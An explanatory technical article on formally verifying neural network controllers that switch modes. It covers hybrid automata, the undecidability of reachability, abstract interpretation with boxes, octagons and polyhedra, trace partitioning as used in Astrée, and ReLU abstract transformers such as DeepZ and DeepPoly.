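# Formal verification of neural network controllers that switch between modes

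## Controllers with modes, and what a safety proof must show

A neural network controller is a program that uses one or more trained neural networks to steer a physical system such as a car, a drone or an aircraft. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, here that it never enters a dangerous state. Many learned controllers switch among a finite number of modes, each of which uses a different network, or a distinct behaviour of the same network, to compute the commands. Switching makes the proof harder because two nearly identical states on either side of a switching threshold can lead to very different commands, and a method that merges the two sides describes both poorly. Abstract interpretation, a technique for computing with whole sets of program states at once, is one of the main approaches to such proofs.

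Roboticists usually call a learned controller a policy. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) attributes the demand for proofs to known weaknesses of these policies: it is hard to tell why a network outputs a particular command, networks often perform badly in situations unlike their training data, and small crafted changes to the input can cause errors.

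### The closed loop

The physical system is the plant. Plant and controller together form a closed loop: the controller reads the plant's state and issues a command, the command changes the state, and the controller reads the new state. One such round is a control step. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write the loop in its barest form as two equations:

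u_k = N(x_{k−1})

x_k = P(x_{k−1}, u_k)

Here x is the state, N the network, u the command and P the plant. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) uses a more realistic loop. The plant's state changes continuously according to a differential equation, while the controller runs once every T seconds. The controller reads the state at the start of a period, and the command it computes takes effect at the start of the next period and stays constant until that period ends. This delay accounts for the time a real processor needs to run the network.

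Much of the research on verifying neural networks proves properties of the network alone, without the control loop in which it operates. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give an example of such a property from aircraft collision avoidance, that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The aircraft can still collide even if the network satisfies this property in every case, because the property doesn't cover how the aircraft responds to the turn or what the network commands a second later. Clavière and colleagues add that there is usually no complete specification for the network to meet, since its training examples define the desired output only at scattered points. They conclude that the proof should be about the loop.

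### Where the modes come from

Ordinary code can do the switching. In the controller model of Clavière and colleagues, the command from the previous step determines which of several trained networks runs in the current step. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, works this way. The code can also choose a mode by testing the state. *From Global to Local* (2026) describes a controller that runs a learned policy wherever a certificate covers the current state and otherwise switches to a model-based planner. The planner also takes over once the system has reached its target, because the learned policy might let the system drift out again. The certificates are probabilistic, which is weaker than a proof. The test that determines the next mode is called the branch condition, and in these controllers it is a readable line of code.

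In other controllers, a neural network predicts the mode from observations, such as a laser scan of the walls around a car. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a similar controller for F1/10, a small model racing car. The controller's commands depend on the segment of track the car is in, but an oracle supplies the segment, so the result that the car can safely drive any sequence of segments assumes perfect detection. A trained predictor's output is a learned branch condition that is sometimes wrong, so a proof about the control loop must also cover its mistakes.

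A single network can also contain modes, even when the program has no visible switch. Most networks in this field use ReLUs, units that compute max(0, x). For a given input, some ReLUs are on and pass their value along, while the others are off and output zero. The record of which units are on and which are off is called the activation pattern. For all inputs that share a pattern, the network computes the same linear formula plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and training may arrange the pieces into behaviours that an observer would call modes.

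Schilling and Zimmermann build an extreme case by hand: a controller that is one fixed network but in effect has as many modes as a small program has lines. One of the network's three inputs stores a line number, and the network contains a block for each instruction of the program. All the blocks run at every step, but only the one whose number matches the stored line number executes its instruction. The others pass their inputs through unchanged.

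### Hybrid automata and the safety question

The hybrid automaton is the usual mathematical model for systems that mix modes with continuous quantities. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) introduces it with a thermostat. In mode Off the temperature x changes at the rate −0.1x, and in mode On at the rate 5 − 0.1x. The system starts in Off at 20 degrees. The heater may turn on below 19 degrees and must turn on by 18; it may turn off above 21 and must turn off by 22.

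In general a hybrid automaton consists of:

- a finite set of modes and a finite set of real-valued variables;
- for each mode, a law for how the variables move, and a condition under which the system may stay in that mode;
- transitions between modes, each with a guard (the branch condition under which it may happen) and a reset (what it does to the variables);
- a set of initial states.

A state consists of the current mode and the values of the variables. At 20 degrees, the thermostat's temperature falls by 2 degrees per unit of time in Off and rises by 3 in On, so the temperature alone does not determine what happens next. Clavière and colleagues include the current command in the state of their loop, which is necessary because that command selects the next network.

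Control in discrete steps fits the same definition. The variables stay constant within a mode, and each transition computes the next state by a formula such as x⁺ = Ax + b. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) points out that hybrid automata can express such systems, and chaotic ones, even when the motion within each mode is very simple.

The word "mode" has a second, potentially confusing meaning in this literature. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the network itself into a hybrid automaton, so that existing tools for hybrid automata can analyse network and plant together. It takes networks built from sigmoids, S-shaped units that solve a quadratic differential equation. Running the equation for a set time gives the same result as evaluating a layer, and a network with L layers becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes. These modes are stages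 of one calculation and are unrelated to how the controller drives the plant.

A safety specification defines some states as unsafe, such as those in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other. The reachable set contains every state that the loop can enter from its initial states. The system is safe if this set contains no unsafe states.

Some proofs cover a fixed horizon. Clavière and colleagues use 20 seconds for an aircraft encounter because they reason that one aircraft will have left the other's sensor range by then. Ivanov and colleagues pose the safety question for all times t ≥ 0. A fixed horizon is enough when the task ends by itself, but a vehicle that keeps driving needs a proof that covers all future times. Such a proof typically uses an invariant, a set of states that the loop cannot leave once inside. If the invariant contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones,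 the system is always safe. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) mentions another approach, which is to replace the continuous state space with a discrete model and reason about infinite runs of that model.

### Why tests and exact computation fall short

A test, or a systematic search for a failing run (falsification), can show that a system is unsafe by finding a single collision. No number of clean runs can prove it safe, because the initial states form a continuum and tests sample only finitely many. Statistics does not help much at the failure rates regulators require. Clavière and colleagues quote a typical aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the usual rule of thumb, supporting that figure with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

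In general, the reachable set cannot be computed exactly. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) examines which kinds of hybrid automata allow it. If the only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same speed, an algorithm can always determine which states are reachable. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every such automaton. According to Doyen and colleagues, the problem remains undecidable for a broad class of hybrid automata even when the total duration is bounded.

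A neural network controller can cause the same difficulty even when the plant is trivial. Schilling and Zimmermann built their program-running network to show this. The plant only returns the command as the next state. The program uses two counters, with instructions to add one, subtract one, and jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts.

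The network carries out one instruction per control step. To find the active line it needs a test that gives 1 when the stored line number p equals ℓ and 0 otherwise, and for whole numbers three ReLUs suffice:

max(0, p − ℓ + 1) − 2·max(0, p − ℓ) + max(0, p − ℓ − 1)

The loop reaches a state with the line number of the final STOP line exactly when the program halts. An algorithm for the safety question would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The construction needs only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single initial state. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) similarly shows that, for linear plants with ReLU controllers, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the loop always settles back to its resting point.

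These are worst-case constructions, and engineers don't train controllers to run counter programs. For a fixed number of control steps and a plant that is linear in each mode, the exact reachable set is computable, since a ReLU network turns a set bounded by flat faces into finitely many sets of the same kind. However, computing it can take too long. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that deciding whether a network can produce a given kind of output is NP-hard even for a single pass through a network with one hidden layer and one output, so an efficient method for all cases is very unlikely to exist.

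A network with 300 ReLUs, the size of each ACAS Xu network, has 2^300 conceivable activation patterns. Only a small fraction can occur for any real input, but the number of pieces can multiply at every control step, and m modes allow up to m^k mode sequences after k steps. Plants with nonlinear dynamics are even harder to analyze, because their exact reachable sets often have no usable finite description.

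Schilling and Zimmermann show that, for a class of plants that includes multi-mode linear ones, there is a procedure that will eventually find an unsafe run if one exists. Otherwise, it may run forever.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation gives up exactness to get an answer in finite time. Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised it in the late 1970s for ordinary computer programs. The analysis computes an abstract set, called an over-approximation, that is simpler than the exact set of reachable states (the concrete set) and contains all of it. If the abstract set contains no unsafe state, neither does the concrete set, so the system is safe.

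The simpler sets come from an abstract domain, a family of set descriptions together with the operations needed to compute on them. Intervals are the plainest example. Suppose a number lies somewhere in [−1, 2] and passes through a ReLU. The result lies in [0, 2], and in general the interval [l, u] goes to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. A rule of this sort, from a description of the inputs to a description that covers all the outputs, is a transformer. Write γ(a) for the set of states that a description a stands for. A transformer F♯ for an operation F is sound when

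F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)) for every a.

A transformer is sound if the set it returns contains the result of applying the real operation to every state in the input set. Sound transformers chain together, so if every network layer, plant movement and test has one, applying them in order encloses every possible outcome of a control step. A proof about a large system then comes down to many small rules that someone can check one at a time.

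A branch condition splits the set in two. If x is in [−1, 2], the branch for x ≥ 0 continues with [0, 2] and the other branch with [−1, 0]. (The second interval includes 0, which never reaches that branch, but the analysis is still sound if the set is slightly too large.) Each branch then transforms its own interval. Where the branches meet again, a standard analysis merges the two results into one description that contains both, an operation called the join.

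Joins lose information. The join of [0, 1] and [4, 5] is [0, 5], the smallest interval containing both, which includes the gap between them. If the unsafe states lie around 2, the analysis raises a false alarm, reporting a possible failure although no run comes near those states. A sound analysis never declares an unsafe system safe, but it may well fail to prove that a safe system is safe, and the user cannot tell from the alarm alone whether the system is unsafe. Partitioning avoids this false alarm by keeping the two intervals apart under separate labels, but the analysis must then track more sets.

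Domains are usually lattices, which means that any two descriptions have a smallest one that contains both (the join) and a largest one that both contain (the meet). This matters most for loops, where the analysis starts with the initial states, applies the transformer for one step, joins the result to what it already has, and repeats. Once a round adds nothing new, the set is an invariant. The rounds may never end, as with the intervals [0, 1], [0, 2], [0, 3] and so on. Widening forces them to stop by jumping ahead to a larger set.

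### Boxes, octagons and polyhedra

With more than one variable, the choice of domain determines which relations between variables the analysis preserves. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a command y always equals 2x. The true set of pairs (x, y) is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 2).

Using one interval per variable encloses that segment in an axis-aligned rectangle, with x from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 2. Such a set is called a box in any number of dimensions. Storing a box takes two numbers per variable, but it does not record how x and y are related.

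An octagon also bounds the sums and differences of pairs of variables. In the picture, it can cut the rectangle's corners at 45 degrees, so it has at most eight sides. Here y − x lies between 0 and 1, so the cuts leave a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), which has half the rectangle's area.

A polyhedron is the set of solutions to a finite list of linear inequalities, so its sides can lie at any angle. It can express y = 2x directly, so it represents the segment exactly.

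The difference affects later calculations. Suppose the next line computes y − 2x, which is always 0. The best bound the box can give is −2 to 2. The octagon gives −1 to 1, and the polyhedron gives exactly 0.

More precise shapes require more computation. The number of constraints in an octagon grows with the square of the number of variables, and polyhedra can be far more demanding. Doyen and colleagues note that some operations on polyhedra are efficient only on a list of faces and others only on a list of corners. Converting between the two can take exponential time, since a cube in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2^n corners. Some shapes also have no tightest enclosing polyhedron. For example, any polygon around a disc can be made tighter by cutting off part of a corner.

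Boxes, octagons, polyhedra and zonotopes (symmetric shapes that are popular for analysing networks) are all convex, which means that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. Joining two well-separated sets in any of these domains therefore fills the space between them, no matter how much computation the analyst uses.

### A vehicle and a barrier

A small example has this difficulty in one dimension. A vehicle's state is its sideways offset x from the middle of the road, initially anywhere in [−1, 1], with positive values to the right. The controller has two modes:

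- in mode R, which it uses when x ≥ 0, the next offset is x/2 + 1;
- in mode L, which it uses when x < 0, the next offset is x/2 − 1.

From the first control step after the start, a barrier occupies every offset with |x| below 0.8. The vehicle may start inside that band, but any later offset in it is a collision. For instance, a vehicle that starts at 0.4 is in mode R and moves to 1.2 and then to 1.6.

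This example can be written as a hybrid automaton with one variable, two modes, the guards x ≥ 0 and x < 0, and the two formulas as resets. Both versions of the safety question apply: whether every vehicle misses the barrier at the next step, and whether it misses the barrier at every future step.

The test x ≥ 0 could be a line of code or the output of a mode predictor. The predictor would estimate from a camera image which side of the road the vehicle is on, and it may be wrong when x is close to 0. A single network could also replace both formulas, but it could not reproduce them exactly. The next offset jumps from just below −1 to 1 at x = 0, whereas a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate the jump with a steep ramp.

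## Splitting reachable states by branch conditions

The vehicle in the example never hits the barrier at its next step, but a standard analysis with boxes can't prove this. Suppose the test x ≥ 0 is an ordinary line of code that splits the initial set [−1, 1] in two. Mode R maps [0, 1] to [1, 1.5], and mode L maps [−1, 0) to [−1.5, −1). Neither result overlaps the barrier, which covers offsets between −0.8 and 0.8. The two branches meet at the next line of the program, where the analysis joins their results into [−1.5, 1.5]. This interval contains the whole barrier, so the analysis raises a false alarm.

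A more precise convex domain doesn't help. With a single variable, octagons and polyhedra are intervals too. Using a polyhedron to relate the old offset x to the new offset x′ doesn't help either. The possible pairs (x, x′) form two parallel segments, one from (−1, −1.5) to (0, −1) and one from (0, 1) to (1, 1.5). Any convex set that contains both segments also contains (0, 0), which puts the new offset in the middle of the barrier.

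Some non-convex domains avoid a false alarm only because the program's values happen to suit them. Rival and Mauborgne, in *The Trace Partitioning Abstract Domain*, discuss a program that sets a variable to −1 if x is negative and to 1 otherwise, and then divides by it. Intervals give [−1, 1] for the divisor, which includes 0, so the analysis raises a false alarm about division by zero. A domain that describes integers by their remainders can express "odd number", which excludes 0 and removes the alarm. It would fail if a third branch could set the variable to 2, because −1, 1 and 2 don't all have the same remainder for any modulus above 1. Keeping the results of the branches separate is the more general remedy.

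### Unions, and labels for their members

The most direct way to keep reachable sets separate is disjunctive completion, which adds to a domain every union of its elements. The analysis of the vehicle then keeps a list of two intervals, [−1.5, −1) and [1, 1.5]. Each transformer processes each interval separately, and a join combines two lists without losing information, so the barrier check succeeds.

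In the lecture slides *Partitioning abstractions*, Rival (2021) explains why analysers rarely use the full construction. A domain with n elements can grow to 2^n. If the original elements are single integers, the completed domain contains every set of integers, including infinite ones that no computer can store. There is also no general way to define widening, which loop analysis needs when the list keeps growing. A common compromise is to allow at most k members, but the join must then choose which ones to merge, and a plain list does not indicate which belong together. In the vehicle example, merging [1, 1.5] with the following step's [1.5, 1.75] does no harm, while merging it with [−1.5, −1) brings the false alarm back.

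Labels supply that information. Instead of a list, the analysis stores a function from labels to sets, which amounts to a collection of implications: if the label is R, the offset is in [1, 1.5]; if the label is L, it is in [−1.5, −1). Two such functions F and G are joined one label at a time:

(F ⊔ G)(p) = F(p) ⊔ G(p) for every label p.

Sets with different labels never mix. What remains is to decide where the labels come from.

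State partitioning labels each state by its current values, such as the sign of a number or the value of a Boolean variable. It works well when the program's variables show directly which states belong together. However, N Boolean variables can produce 2^N labels, and the analysis must sort the states again every time the program assigns a value to one of these variables.

Sorting can lose precision. In one of Rival's examples, a program assigns the result of the test x ≤ 7 to a variable b. Before the assignment, one part has b true and x ≥ 15, and another has b false and x between 6 and 8. Afterwards, b is false for x = 8 and for every x ≥ 15, so these states share a label. Their join is x ≥ 8, which wrongly includes the values 9 to 14.

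### Labels from the history of a run

Trace partitioning labels states by what happened earlier in the run. A trace is the sequence of states that a run passes through, and a label records a fact about the trace, such as "took the true branch at line 1". Later assignments can't change which branch a run took, so the analysis never has to sort the states again.

In the simplest case, the analysis just postpones the join. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, a 2003 description of the program analyser Astrée, explains this as a change to the code. The analyser treats

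if (c) { S1 } else { S2 } rest

as if the programmer had written

if (c) { S1; rest } else { S2; rest }.

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* limits splitting by branch condition to a few functions that the user selects, because each postponed join means analysing the rest of the function twice.

For the vehicle, the analysis now runs the barrier check separately on each branch, with [1, 1.5] in one and [−1.5, −1) in the other, and both checks pass. It can then join the results without losing the proof. The joined set [−1.5, 1.5] still contains the barrier, but the check is already over, and the test x ≥ 0 splits the set again at the next control step. Mode R then turns [0, 1.5] into [1, 1.75], mode L produces the mirror image, and both checks pass again. The joined set keeps growing but stays within [−2, 2], so two parts are enough at every step.

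A history can also separate states that share the same current mode. Suppose that after the first step the controller always switched to a third mode, H, which holds the offset constant. Every vehicle would then be in mode H, some to the left of the barrier and some to the right, and a single box for mode H would again span the barrier. The labels "R, then H" and "L, then H" would keep the two groups apart. State partitioning would also separate them, but only if someone chose the sign of x as the label.

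Besides branches, labels can record the value that a variable had at a chosen point, as in Mauborgne and Rival's earlier paper, *Trace Partitioning in Abstract Interpretation Based Static Analyzers* (2005). Their example updates x to (x·r + s)/(r + 1), where r is a whole number from 0 to 50 and s lies between −100 and 100. The result is a weighted average of x and s, so if x starts in [−100, 100], it stays there. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of r as unrelated and returns [−5100, 5100]. With one label for each value of r, the analysis gets [−100, 100] in all 51 cases and can merge them immediately after the assignment.

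All these labels are safe to use as long as every run carries at least one of them. Mauborgne and Rival prove that the labelled description is then at least as precise as the plain set of reachable states, and strictly more precise if the labels separate two groups of runs that have a state in common. This theorem compares only what the two descriptions can express, so a particular analysis may still be less precise with labels. Rival and Mauborgne point out that widening can return a larger set for a smaller input, so a local gain in precision is sometimes lost later.

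### A decision tree of branch conditions

In *A Binary Decision Tree Abstract Domain Functor*, Chen and Cousot (2015) take the labels from the program's branch conditions and arrange them in a tree. They start from the branch condition path, which summarizes a run by dropping its assignments and loop conditions and keeping only the last outcome of each remaining test. A program with three tests in a row has at most eight such paths. The vehicle's program has one test inside its control loop, so it has only two paths, however many steps the vehicle takes.

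Each inner node of the tree holds a branch condition, and each leaf holds an element of an ordinary domain, such as a box or a polyhedron. The notation

[x ≥ 0 : A, B]

means that the state is in A if x ≥ 0 and in B otherwise. The meaning of a tree therefore depends on the current values of the variables, as in state partitioning, although the program's control flow supplies the tests.

The operations work leaf by leaf, with some corrections:

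- **Join.** If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the leaves at the end of the same path in two trees, and β₁, …, βₙ are the conditions along that path, the new leaf is (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂) ⊓ β₁ ⊓ … ⊓ βₙ. The symbol ⊓ stands for the meet, so the formula re-imposes the path's conditions on the joined set.
- **Widening.** The formula is the same with widening in place of ⊔. The correction matters more here, because widening often removes a bound entirely and the path's conditions can restore it.
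- **New test.** When the analysis first meets a test B, it replaces each leaf p with a small tree [B : p ⊓ B, p ⊓ ¬B]. If B lies inside one branch of an earlier test, only the leaves on that side split.
- **Assignment.** The leaf domain carries out the assignment in every leaf. Some states may then violate the conditions on their path, and the analysis moves them to the leaf where they now belong. For example, adding 1 to x turns the tree [x ≤ 50 : 0 ≤ x ≤ 50, empty] into [x ≤ 50 : 1 ≤ x ≤ 50, x = 51].

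Chen and Cousot demonstrate the domain on a short loop. Both x and y start at 0, and the loop runs as long as y ≥ 0. In each round, y rises by 1 if x ≤ 50 and falls by 1 otherwise, and then x rises by 1. The point (x, y) climbs along a diagonal to (51, 51) and descends along another to (103, −1), where the loop ends. Three analyses find these invariants at the head of the loop:

| Domain | Invariant |
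|---|---|
| Boxes | x ≥ 0 and y ≥ −1 |
| Polyhedra | y ≥ −1, x ≥ y and x + 52y ≥ 0 |
| Tree split at x ≤ 50, with polyhedra as leaves | if x ≤ 50: 0 ≤ x ≤ 50 and y = x; otherwise: 51 ≤ x ≤ 103 and y = 102 − x |

The tree's invariant is exact. Boxes and polyhedra both lose the upper bound on x, and neither excludes states such as (51, 0), which the program never enters. Better widening would not let polyhedra exclude (51, 0), because the point lies inside the smallest convex set that contains all the reachable points, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (51, 51) and (103, −1).

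The tree analysis starts with the single point (0, 0). It splits the leaf at the test x ≤ 50, leaving the right-hand leaf empty. One round of the loop adds the point (1, 1), and the join is the segment 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = x. Widening extends the segment to the half-line x ≥ 0, y = x, and the path's condition restricts it to x ≤ 50. In the next round, the assignment to x produces the point (51, 51), which exceeds the threshold and moves to the right-hand leaf. That leaf grows into a segment of the line y = 102 − x, which widening extends to the right without limit. The loop condition y ≥ 0 then limits x to 102 before the last round, which raises x to 103.

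The choice of leaf domain also matters, because boxes at the leaves could not express y = x. Chen and Cousot report no measurements on larger programs, and they acknowledge that the tree may grow exponentially with the number of tests. They suggest removing the tests that contribute least, or using only tests inside loops.

### How Astrée chooses its partitions

The best measurements of trace partitioning come from Astrée, which checks C programs for run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds array accesses. Its main targets have been large embedded programs, including avionics software, that repeat one main loop at every clock tick, as a controller's code does.

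Astrée makes most of its choices about where to partition before the analysis begins. A first pass scans the code for patterns in which partitioning has helped before, and inserts instructions to create parts or merge them. One pattern is a sequence of tests in which a later test depends on an earlier one. Others involve integers that the program uses to index a table. During the analysis, Astrée can ignore an instruction that would require too much computation, for instance if a variable could take more than about a thousand values.

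A typical case is control software that computes a piecewise function from a table. Rival and Mauborgne use a function that equals −1 for x ≤ −1 and 0.5x − 0.5 for x between −1 and 1, with further pieces beyond. A loop searches for the piece that applies to x. For inputs from −100 to 0, an interval analysis that doesn't track which piece goes with which values of x applies the second formula to −100 and finds outputs as low as −50.5. Astrée separates the runs by the number of loop iterations, so it applies the second formula only where x ≥ −1 and obtains the exact range, from −1 to −0.5. Activation patterns similarly divide the inputs of a ReLU network into regions where the network is linear.

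Rival and Mauborgne (the article appeared in 2007) measured what all this gains and costs on six programs. Two small ones produced the same number of alarms with and without partitioning. The results for the four large ones, each without partitioning and then with it, were:

| Lines of code | Alarms | Time (minutes) | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 (older program) | 750 → 0 | 27 → 47 | 660 → 636 |
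| 70,000 (newer program) | 443 → 0 | 15 → 18 | 376 → 434 |
| 226,000 | 5,402 → 0 | 621 → 284 | 1,341 → 1,533 |
| 400,000 | 7,524 → 0 | 569 → 608 | 2,040 → 2,423 |

Since the partitioned analysis raised no alarms on these programs, every alarm in the analysis without partitioning was false. Few partitions were necessary. In the largest program, Astrée partitioned 2,802 of the 17,562 conditionals, or 16%, and nearly all the inner loops.

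Partitioning saved time on the 226,000-line program because it cut the number of rounds of the main loop from 282 to 51, although each round takes longer when there are more parts. Rival and Mauborgne explain that an imprecise analysis tends to widen through a longer series of ranges before stabilising, and also has to explore branches that a more precise one can rule out. They caution that nobody can reliably predict the running time. Switching off only the partitioning of conditionals was far worse than switching off all partitioning, as the analysis of the same program then took about 55 hours and still raised 5,190 alarms.

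These experiments are strong evidence that selective partitioning is computationally feasible for industrial-size code. However, they cover only errors in the code, and none of the programs runs a neural network or includes a model of the plant.

Astrée later gained a feature even closer to controller modes. According to AbsInt's release notes, *Astrée and RuleChecker release 19.04*, a programmer can mark a variable that encodes the state of a finite-state machine. The analyser then tracks the variable's values separately until it reaches an instruction to merge them. It can also detect common state-machine patterns automatically, and AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 24.10* adds settings for that detection.

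### How many parts, and when to merge them

If an analysis never merges parts, each test can double their number, so a sequence of n tests produces up to 2^n parts. A test inside a control loop can multiply the number again at every step. Over 20 steps, a controller with two modes has about a million possible mode sequences, and one with five modes has about 95 trillion. According to Rival and Mauborgne, the first trace partitioning framework had this kind of exponential growth. Maria Handjieva and Stanislas Tzolovski published that framework in 1998, and it had no way to merge parts.

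Many of the sequences never occur. A vehicle that starts in mode R moves to an offset of at least 1 and stays in mode R, so only two of the million sequences can occur. An analysis can discard a part as soon as its set is empty. *Computing Maximum Fixed Point Solutions over Feasible Paths in Data Flow Analyses* (2022) keeps information separate only where doing so helps to exclude a path that no run can follow. An analysis can also avoid a long list by searching for paths only when it needs them. *Succinct Representations for Abstract Interpretation* (2012) does this with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula.

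Merging can make impossible sequences of modes look possible again. After the vehicle's first step, each of the two separate parts leads to a single mode. Once the analysis merges them into [−1.5, 1.5], each mode appears able to follow the other. This is harmless for the vehicle because both modes steer away from the barrier from anywhere on their own side. In a controller where a particular switch is dangerous, the same merge could cause a false alarm several steps after the merge.

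Rival advises keeping parts separate for as long as the distinction is useful and then merging them, but it is hard to know when to merge. For a controller, a natural choice is to merge parts that are in the same mode, which leaves at most one part per mode after every step. This works for R and L but fails for the holding mode H, where the important difference is in what happened earlier. Capping the number of parts bounds the amount of computation, but the result then depends on which parts the analysis merges. As a safeguard, Astrée blocks any label that mentions the same program point twice, so it can distinguish the branches within one iteration of the main loop but not record which branch the same test took in each of several iterations.

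More recent work looks for the smallest partition that proves the property. *Trace Partitioning as an Optimization Problem* (Babu M, Lemerre and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of partition as a search among refined versions of the program. BINSEC's summary of that paper, *SAS'24* (2024), gives an example program with an unreachable error. Two of the refinements it shows are enough to prove that the error is unreachable, and one of them is as small as possible. Separating every run would also work there, but it often makes the number of paths grow explosively.

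### From program branches to controller modes

A controller that switches in ordinary code fits this scheme closely. The switching test is the branch condition, and each branch runs its mode's network and then lets the plant respond. The control loop is the program's main loop, and the analysis checks the safety specification in each round. Creating labels, joining sets with the same label and merging parts work as before. The soundness argument still holds because it requires only that the labels cover every run and that each transformer is sound.

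The analysis may have to approximate the branch condition. A condition such as x ≥ 0 splits a box into two boxes, but a diagonal condition such as x ≥ y does not, and a test on the distance to another aircraft has a curved boundary that polyhedra can't represent exactly. The analysis must then enlarge the set for each branch until it contains every state that can take that branch. The enlarged sets overlap near the boundary, so some states appear in two modes. This makes the analysis less precise, but it is still sound.

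The controller evaluates its test once, at the start of a control step, and the plant keeps moving afterwards. Halfway through the step, a vehicle in mode R may have crossed to x < 0 while the command from mode R is still in force. A tree split at x ≥ 0 would move this state to the other leaf, which correctly describes x but no longer identifies the active mode. Deleting the state because it violates x ≥ 0 would be unsound. The active mode therefore needs its own label, which changes only when the controller switches.

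Clavière and colleagues label each box of plant states with the command currently in force. For example, they pair the command to keep flying straight with a box in which another aircraft is 8,000 to 8,500 feet ahead and approaching. The reachable set is a finite collection of these pairs, so two identical boxes with different commands remain separate. In program analysis terms, the command is a variable with a few possible values, and the pairs partition the states by its value.

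The method needs a condition that the analysis can apply to a set of states. An ordinary branch condition is written explicitly in code, but a learned one is implicit in a network's weights. Even when the condition is explicit, the body of each branch is much harder to analyze than in the vehicle example, where computing x/2 + 1 on an interval takes two additions and two divisions. A real mode needs an abstract transformer for an entire network and another for the plant's motion. Any precision these transformers lose makes the parts of the split set larger, however well the labels keep them separate.

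## Carrying a set of states through the network and the plant

A feedforward network alternates between two operations. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants, y = Wx + b, and then each unit applies a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, to its own value. An analysis needs a sound transformer for each operation.

Affine layers are easy to handle. For a box of inputs with centre c and half-widths r, the smallest box around the outputs has centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The outputs usually depend on one another because they come from the same inputs, and a zonotope preserves this dependence, which the box loses. It describes the inputs as x = c + Gε, where each noise term in the list ε can take any value between −1 and 1, and the matrix G gives the effect of each noise term on each variable. The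 layer turns this into (Wc + b) + (WG)ε, which is exact and uses the same noise terms.

### Enclosing a ReLU

A ReLU with an input in [l, u] is just as easy if its sign is certain. If l ≥ 0 the output equals the input, and if u ≤ 0 the output is 0. The difficult case is l < 0 < u, where the graph of the function has a corner at 0. Any convex set that contains the graph also contains points that are not on it. The common transformers differ in how many such points they add:

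| Transformer | Bounds on the output y | Area for l = −1, u = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 ≤ y ≤ u | 6 |
| Zonotope band | λx ≤ y ≤ λx − λl | 2 |
| Single lower line | αx ≤ y ≤ λx − λl | 1.5 (with α = 1) |
| Triangle | y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ λx − λl | 1 |

Here λ = u/(u − l) is the slope of the line joining the two ends of the graph, and α is an adjustable slope between 0 and 1. The triangle is the smallest convex set containing the graph.

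The zonotope's band has parallel sides because zonotopes are symmetric. The band is y = λx + μ + με′, where μ = −λl/2 and ε′ is a new noise term. In the example, it allows outputs as low as −2/3, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. But it preserves the dependence of y on x, which the interval rule discards.

A network with two ReLUs shows why the connection matters. It computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), for x in [−1, 1]. The interval rule gives [0, 1] for each ReLU and [0, 2] for the sum, twice the true range. With bands, λ is 1/2 for both ReLUs:

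max(0, x) is enclosed by x/2 + 1/4 + ε₁/4

max(0, −x) is enclosed by −x/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4

The two x terms cancel, so the sum is 1/2 + ε₁/4 + ε₂/4. This gives the interval [0, 1], which is exact even though the two bands are not.

These transformers date from 2018 and 2019. AI2, by Timon Gehr and colleagues, treats a ReLU like a branch in a program. It cuts the zonotope at x = 0, transforms the two halves and joins them. DeepZ, by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, replaces the cut and join with the band. ReluVal, by Shiqi Wang and colleagues, keeps a linear formula in the network's inputs for as long as possible, switches to an interval when a ReLU's sign is uncertain, and splits the input set if the result is too loose. DeepPoly, also by Singh and colleagues, uses a single lower line and picks α = 0 or α = 1, whichever gives the smaller area.

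DeepPoly and the closely related CROWN work backwards through the network. To find a lower bound on an output, they replace each unit with its lower line if the unit's coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative, until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + b that never exceeds the true output. Its minimum over a box is easy to calculate by setting each input to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end otherwise. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how the verifier α,β-CROWN builds on this by splitting the box and repeating the calculation when a bound is inconclusive, handling tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once on a graphics processor.

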